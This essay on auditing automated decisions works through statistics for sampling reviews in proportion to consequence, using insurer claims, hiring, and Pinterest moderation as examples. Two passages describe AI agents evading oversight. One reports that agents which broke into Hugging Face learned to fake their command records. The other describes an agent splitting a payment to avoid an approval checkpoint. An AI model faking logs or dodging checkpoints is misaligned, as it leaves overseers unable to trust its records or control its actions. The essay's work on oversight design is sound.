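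A 2022 review by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined only refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers. These private insurers provide Medicare coverage, mostly to people aged 65 and over, for a largely fixed payment per member, so they save money when they refuse care. The reviewers took a stratified random sample of 250 refused requests for advance approval and 250 refused payments, all from 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the refused payments met both those rules and the insurer's own billing rules.

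These figures are also shares of cases, specifically of refused requests rather than all requests. If an insurer refused 5% of requests and 13% of those refusals were wrong, it would have wrongly refused 0.65% of all requests. Samples of 250 have a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points either way, and one week in 2019 is weak evidence of what insurers do now.

When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that a patient has already received, the loss from a wrong refusal can't normally exceed the amount billed. Reviewers could sample those refusals in proportion to that amount and estimate the money wrongly withheld, with every taint between 0 and 1. But when an insurer refuses advance approval, the patient may go without the treatment. The price of a scan would be a poor weight for such a refusal, because it is a poor measure of the harm from a missed diagnosis.

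## When reviews of automated decisions can be weighted by consequence

Like an auditor, an insurer that lets software decide claims can't check every decision, and some mistakes matter more than others. The insurer could copy the auditor's method by giving each decision a size that reflects what is at stake, selecting decisions for review in proportion to that size, and calculating an upper limit on the total harm. The argument for doing so has six premises.

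1. Every decision has a size that reviewers know before they review it.
2. An error can't do more harm than the size of the decision.
3. Harms add up in a single unit.
4. A review reveals the right answer.
5. The list of decisions is complete.
6. Neither the system nor its owner can make a decision look smaller to escape review.

A receivables ledger roughly meets all six when the auditor is testing for overstatement. Decisions about people can fail any of them, though some of the failures are easy to fix.

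### Ten thousand claim decisions

Suppose the insurer's system decides 10,000 claims in a month. It pays 8,000 of them in full, at a cost of $8 million, and refuses the other 2,000, which totaled $4 million. The insurer has time for 200 reviews.

If the insurer weights its reviews by payment, all 200 fall on paid claims, because a refusal has a payment of zero. To include refusals, it can weight by the amount claimed instead. The sampling interval is then $12 million divided by 200, or $60,000, and about 67 reviews fall on refusals. A refused claim for $6,000 now has the same 10% chance of review as a paid claim for the same amount.

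But suppose 400 of the refusals are wrong and each was for $100. One refusal in five is then a mistake, yet the 400 account for only $40,000, or 0.33% of the money claimed. Reviewers who make 200 independent draws weighted by amount claimed miss all 400 about half the time, but they would almost never miss them all if every refusal were equally likely to be drawn. The table also gives the opposite case, in which the only mistakes are five wrongly refused claims for $40,000 each.

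| How the insurer spends 200 reviews | Chance of missing all 400 small errors | Chance of missing all 5 large errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| By amount paid | 100% | 100% |
| By amount claimed | 51% | 3.5% |
| Equal chances | 0.03% | 90% |
| 100 by amount claimed, 100 with equal chances | 1.2% | 18% |
| 180 by amount claimed, 20 with equal chances among refusals | 0.6% | 4.6% |

A sample weighted by amount claimed measures how much money was wrongly paid or withheld, while a sample that gives every decision an equal chance of selection measures how many decisions were wrong. If reviewers find no errors in the value-weighted sample, the insurer can put an upper limit of about $180,000 on that amount. The limit is correct, since the true figure is $40,000, but a regulator can learn very little from it about how many people the insurer turned away by mistake.

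The insurer could in theory use either sample to answer the other question, but not well. In the value-weighted sample, a wrong $100 refusal represents $60,000 / $100, or 600 decisions, so the insurer would estimate the number of wrong refusals at zero half the time and at 600 or more the rest of the time, when the true number is 400. In the equal-chance sample, each review represents 50 decisions. If the insurer found one of the five large errors, it would project $2 million, ten times the true amount.

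The last design in the table does well in both cases, but only because the insurer guessed where the small errors were. If the system had instead underpaid 400 small claims, the 20 extra reviews of refusals would not have helped.

### A size known before review

An auditor reads the size of each item off the ledger. Weighting by amount works almost as well for claims, because the claimant names an amount before the system decides. If someone claims $1,000 and the system pays $600, it has overpaid by at most $600 or underpaid by at most $400, so neither error can exceed the $1,000 claimed.

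A rejected job application has no monetary value to weight by, and official rules mostly sort decisions into classes instead. For example, draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies safeguards to decisions that software makes alone and that have significant effects on people (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). If a significant decision counts as 1 and any other as 0, weighting by size gives every significant decision an equal chance of review and leaves out the rest.

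Other schemes grade whole systems. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises a White House memorandum that requires US agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI applications. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) helps Australian agencies assess a proposed use of AI. A single grade for a benefits system can't distinguish its $50 decisions from its $50,000 ones.

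Reviewers can often find a number in the records that measures how much is at stake in a decision, such as months of benefit. Pinterest uses views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest logs an item's views before anyone reviews the item, so the view count is as definite as an amount in a ledger.

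Some available numbers are unsuitable as weights. If an employer weighted reviews of its hiring decisions by salary, for example, most of the reviews would go to applications for the best-paid jobs.

### Whether the size limits the harm

A $100 debt normally contains at most $100 of overstatement, and a wrongly refused $100 claim withholds at most $100. But the harm to the claimant can be far greater, because they may end up in hospital without medicine or lose their home after missing the rent. The right multiple is unknown, but if the harm could reach ten times the amount claimed, a sample of 200 with no errors would put the upper limit on total harm at $1.8 million instead of $180,000.

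The insurer can set each decision's size to its estimate of the largest harm the decision could plausibly cause, much as election officials weight batches by the error they could contain. Overestimating wastes some reviews, but it is safer than underestimating, which can make the upper limit false. Some decisions, such as refusals of urgent treatment, may have no plausible maximum. Reviewers should check all of these separately, as auditors do with balances larger than the sampling interval.

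It is easier for the insurer to claim only that its limit covers money wrongly withheld, and to leave the wider harm to other methods. Pinterest similarly counts views of prohibited content without trying to measure how each view affected the viewer.

### Adding up different harms

Two $500 errors have the same effect on a ledger as one $1,000 error. Harm scores rarely add up this way. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes giving AI agents an impact score from 1 to 10, based on the maximum financial or operational harm a wrong output could cause. An agent that only looks up information scores 1, and one that can change a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. A reviewer who used these scores as weights would select the trading agent's actions ten times as often as the lookups, although the possible losses may differ by a factor of a million.

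In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply an impact score by other factors to decide which AI answers people should check first. They acknowledge that the result can be read as expected benefit only if the impact numbers are meaningful and losses can be added together, and they do not claim that either condition holds in real use.

The choice of weights can greatly change the result. Suppose reviewers find 90 minor errors and 10 severe ones. If a severe error counts as four minor ones, the severe errors make up 31% of the harm. If it counts as nine, they make up half. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tests the same two ratios on AI systems that answer questions about medical images, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 9 for three levels of harm. It measures the largest share of the weighted workload that the AI could handle with a weighted error rate of at most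 20%. Compared with equal weights, the steeper weights cut that share roughly in half on one set of questions and raised it slightly on another. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. Rough harm weights may therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems, but they are a poor basis for setting a limit on total harm.

One repair is to report the result under several sets of weights, which takes only one sample. Reviewers know each decision's chance of selection, so they can divide any measure of harm by that chance and get an unbiased estimate. The estimate becomes less precise if the new measure differs a lot from the one used for selection, as when one $100 refusal represented 600 decisions. The insurer should also avoid netting wrongful payments against wrongful refusals.

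### What a review can establish

An auditor can ask a customer what they owe. The customer's reply may be wrong, but there is a correct amount to find. But nobody will ever learn how well a rejected job applicant would have done the job, so a reviewer can only offer a second opinion. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, measures its system against historical decisions, so a system that repeated the doctors' past mistakes would look accurate.

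In a report on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, warns that assuming operators will inevitably notice anything wrong leads people to rely too much on the system (EDPS, 2025). A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States likewise finds that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful" (ACUS, 2024).

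Reviewers may defer to an answer they have already seen. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to insure software-writing agents, reports that a second expert checked 300 suggested labels and accepted 295 unchanged. The labels may well have been good, but an expert inclined to agree could have produced the same figure.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose the insurer's reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly flag 1% of correct ones. If 4% of decisions are wrong, they flag 4.6%, which is close. But if only 0.33% of the money is wrong, they flag 1.3% of it, about four times the true share. With f as the false-alarm rate and r as the share of errors caught, Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

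true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

For the claims, this gives (1.3% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.33%. The insurer needs to know the false-alarm rate, f, very accurately, though. If it believed f was 1.2%, the same formula would give only 0.11%.

To estimate these rates, experts can review some of the sampled decisions again without seeing the first answer. Dobi and colleagues draw the decisions for this second review with the same weights as the main sample. Otherwise the error rates could come mostly from small, easy cases while the estimate depends on large, difficult ones.

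### Decisions that are not on the list

An auditor can add up a ledger and compare the total with the financial statements, but an organisation that does not know which of its decisions are automated has no list of them to sample from. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and, according to the legal publisher Chambers, concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment without realising it.

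A sample of decisions also leaves out people who never get a decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify, they may never file a claim, and then no sample of claims will include them.

AI agents add another difficulty because the list is often a log of their own activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers do not disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. The log may also be false. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they learned to fake the records of their commands. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that such techniques affected about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. An action with a faked record is still on the list, but a reviewer who relies on the log may misjudge its size.

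As with unrecorded sales, reviewers can find missing items by starting from a source the system doesn't control, such as bank payments, numbered application forms or network traffic, and checking whether each item appears on the list. Pinterest needs this check less for items nobody viewed, because they don't affect the share of views it wants to measure.

### Who sets the size

A manager who lowers the recorded amount of a false debt to make the auditor less likely to select it also reduces the overstatement the entry was meant to create. Reviews of automated decisions lose this protection when a separate score measures the size of each decision's consequences, because the system's owner can lower the score without making the decision less harmful.

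FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reports that officials at US agencies can decide that a use presumed to need extra risk management does not meet the definition, although they must track those decisions. In *Recursive Governance*, the head of the business line that uses the agent assigns the impact score. The company's chief risk officer countersigns it, which helps, although both people work for the company.

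It is safer to take the size used for weighting from someone who has no reason to avoid the review. For example, claimants set the amount claimed, and Pinterest's users generate the views. If only the owner can judge the impact, an outsider can draw an equal-chance sample of the low-scored decisions and score them again. As with zero balances, a clean sample would put an upper bound on how many scores are too low but not on how far off they are, so any decision that could do extreme harm needs a separate rule.

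Weighting in proportion to size protects against splitting a large item into small ones, as it does with false debts in a ledger. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. If payments above $5,000 need approval, an agent can avoid the checkpoint by dividing a $10,000 payment into 100 payments of $100, but the split would not help it avoid a value-weighted sample.

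### Small sums and poor claimants

Refusing a $100 claim may leave a poor family short of food, while a clinic may hardly notice the refusal of a $10,000 claim. Weighting by money makes the clinic's claim a hundred times as likely to get a review. The family may also be less able to appeal, and if so, a review was its best chance of getting the decision corrected.

One reply is to measure size differently. A benefits agency that knows people's incomes could divide each claim by the claimant's monthly income. A $100 claim from someone with $1,000 a month then has a size of 10%, while a $2,000 claim from someone with $40,000 a month has a size of 5%. Weighting by dollar amount would make the second claim 20 times as likely to be reviewed, but this measure makes the first twice as likely. The agency would have to set a minimum income for the calculation, because it can't divide by zero. Many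 insurers couldn't use this measure because they don't know their claimants' incomes.

A simpler measure is the square root of the amount, which reduces the clinic's advantage from 100 to 10. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) reach a similar rule for a different reason in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, a study of measuring customer opinion. They ask how a firm should divide a limited number of human answers among tasks for which AI makes cheap predictions. If w is a task's importance, A the variation that the AI leaves unexplained and c the cost of one answer, the best number of answers is proportional to √(wA/c). A task nine times as important gets only three times as many answers, because each additional answer improves the estimate less than the one before.

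The agency could also guarantee everyone a minimum chance of review. With 10,000 claims, a guarantee of 1% takes up 100 of the 200 reviews. The insurer in the example would then miss all 400 small errors only 1.2% of the time, but a clean result from the remaining 100 value-weighted reviews would give an upper limit of $360,000 instead of $180,000. A very small minimum keeps the estimate unbiased but does little to protect anyone. Pinterest, for example, adds a tiny amount to every item's risk score so that every item it showed that day has some chance of selection, but an item with almost no weight will still hardly ever get a review.

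The third reply is to take a separate equal-chance sample of refusals, as unemployment insurance programmes already do. In the claims example, 20 such reviews were enough to find at least one of the 400 small errors almost every time. They would not measure the error rate well, since 4 wrong refusals out of 20 could easily come from a true rate of 10% or 40%. A separate sample is probably still the best place to start, because it uses few reviews and the agency doesn't first have to decide how much $100 matters to each claimant.

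### Official guidance on review and risk

Public bodies broadly agree that riskier decisions deserve more human attention. In a May checklist, EDPS (2026) calls for oversight in proportion to the risk for individuals and society, with more formal and robust processes for high risks and lighter ones for low risks. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts that sampling may be enough for repetitive work, such as using software to read text from scanned pages, but calls for more detailed review requirements for uses that the state flags as higher-risk.

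The guidance gives much less detail on how to pick the cases. In *Human review*, part of its AI audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, accuracy targets and tolerances, but leaves the choice of method to them. None of these bodies appears to ask that each decision's chance of review be proportional to its consequences.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed the literature. NIST (2026) reports that monitoring methods lack trusted guidelines or standards, and that it is difficult to expand human monitoring as fast as companies release systems. In its summary of the work, NIST lists as an open question whether monitoring should depend on risk level.

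### What researchers have tested

There is little evidence for weighting reviews of decisions about people in this way. No published trial seems to have had reviewers sample benefit, hiring or medical decisions in proportion to a measure of harm and then calculate an upper limit on the total harm. Research from 2025 and 2026 tests parts of the idea, mostly on benchmarks or simulated data.

Pinterest's system, which has run daily for more than a year, is the closest parallel in regular use. It selects items with probability proportional to views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety software. This approximates the ideal weight, which is value times error fraction. An AI model labels each selected item, and Pinterest then divides each result by the item's chance of selection to remove the effect of the weighting. Dobi and colleagues report that samples in three policy areas contained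 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size weighted by views alone. However, they work for Pinterest, and the company keeps the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check the production results.

In their simulations of a population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of which were violations, multiplying each item's weight by its risk score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Raising the score to the fourth power first made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With that power, a violating item with a score of 0.1 has one ten-thousandth of the weight of an equally viewed item with a score of 1, so it dominates the estimate when it does turn up in the sample. A less accurate risk score widened the interval by only 27% or 63%, depending on how bad the score was, and did not bias the estimate.

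Other researchers rank decisions and review only the top of the list. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks hiring decisions by their estimated bias. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random choice. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates. The next 4% added only about 5 percentage points, hardly better than chance, so the score did little to identify the remaining 45%. A ranking also gives no estimate of the harm below the cut-off, because those decisions have no chance of review.

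Park and colleagues' experiment shows how a ranking can place severe errors below less severe ones even when impact is part of the formula. They multiply the estimated chance that an AI answer is wrong by how easily someone could correct it and by its impact, then divide by the cost of review. An answer with a wrong number has an impact of 1 and a correctability of 1.00, which multiply to 1.00. An answer that draws the wrong conclusion has an impact of 3 but a correctability of 0.20, which multiply to 0.60. The wrong number therefore ranks first if both answers are equally likely to be wrong and have the same review cost.

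The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Compared with ranking by risk alone, the formula raised the number of correctable errors that reviewers saw from about 43 to 102. But the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose by about 12 percentage points, and in one run reviewers saw none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. The researchers also chose the impact scores themselves. A formula like this may suit a team that wants to correct as many answers as possible, but it would be a poor way to limit harm.

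A more cautious proposal is to combine targeted and random checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) would let auditors of AI-run research choose work for its importance, its novelty or signs that nobody has reviewed it. It also recommends selecting some work at random or by stratified sampling so that auditors can follow trends. Random checks alone take a lot of effort when failures are rare. If 1% of the work is faulty, auditors need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

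*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects decisions for review by the system's confidence instead of by consequence. People review every decision below a confidence threshold and spot-check the others at random. Each error they find below the threshold lowers it slightly, and each error they find in a spot check raises it sharply. With a 5% spot-check rate and a goal of letting no more than 10% of errors escape, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall. If a system reported full confidence in every decision, people would at first only spot-check its decisions, but the errors they found would raise the threshold until they reviewed every decision.

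In tests on safety judgements, interview transcripts and data labels, the share of errors that escaped was usually close to the target. The method assumes reviewers are always right and counts every error equally. Suppose the insurer made both the 400 mistaken refusals of $100 and the five of $40,000. A method that lets 10% of errors escape could miss all five large ones and 35 small ones, or 85% of the money wrongly withheld. The method should also work if each error counts in proportion to its size, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gibbs and colleagues did not build it that way.

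Ye and colleagues' results give some idea of how much importance weights might save. On a real survey of 68 questions, their method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an even split for the same accuracy. Gains were larger in scenarios they constructed, where error fell by up to 18% when importance, cost or difficulty varied alone, and by up to 40% when all three varied together. A firm whose tasks are about equally important would gain little from weighting them by importance.

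When many small errors share a cause, reviewers may do better to check the system's rules than its individual decisions. The kidney study reduces the system's behaviour to 113 rules, so that clinicians could review those instead of 21,574 organs. The reviewer can keep a rule, send its cases back to doctors one by one, or recommend the opposite action. In a trial run, the review flagged rules covering 32% of the kidneys in the group with weaker certification and 10% in the group with stronger certification. An AI agent chose the medical literature and developed the criteria for that trial, and clinicians have not yet confirmed that the flagged rules are wrong.

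If one faulty rule caused the 400 wrong refusals in the claims example, a reviewer could find them all at once by reading the rules. The insurer could even select rules for review in proportion to the money each one decides. However, reading the rules would not show where the system applied a sound rule to the wrong facts, so the insurer would still need to sample some individual decisions.
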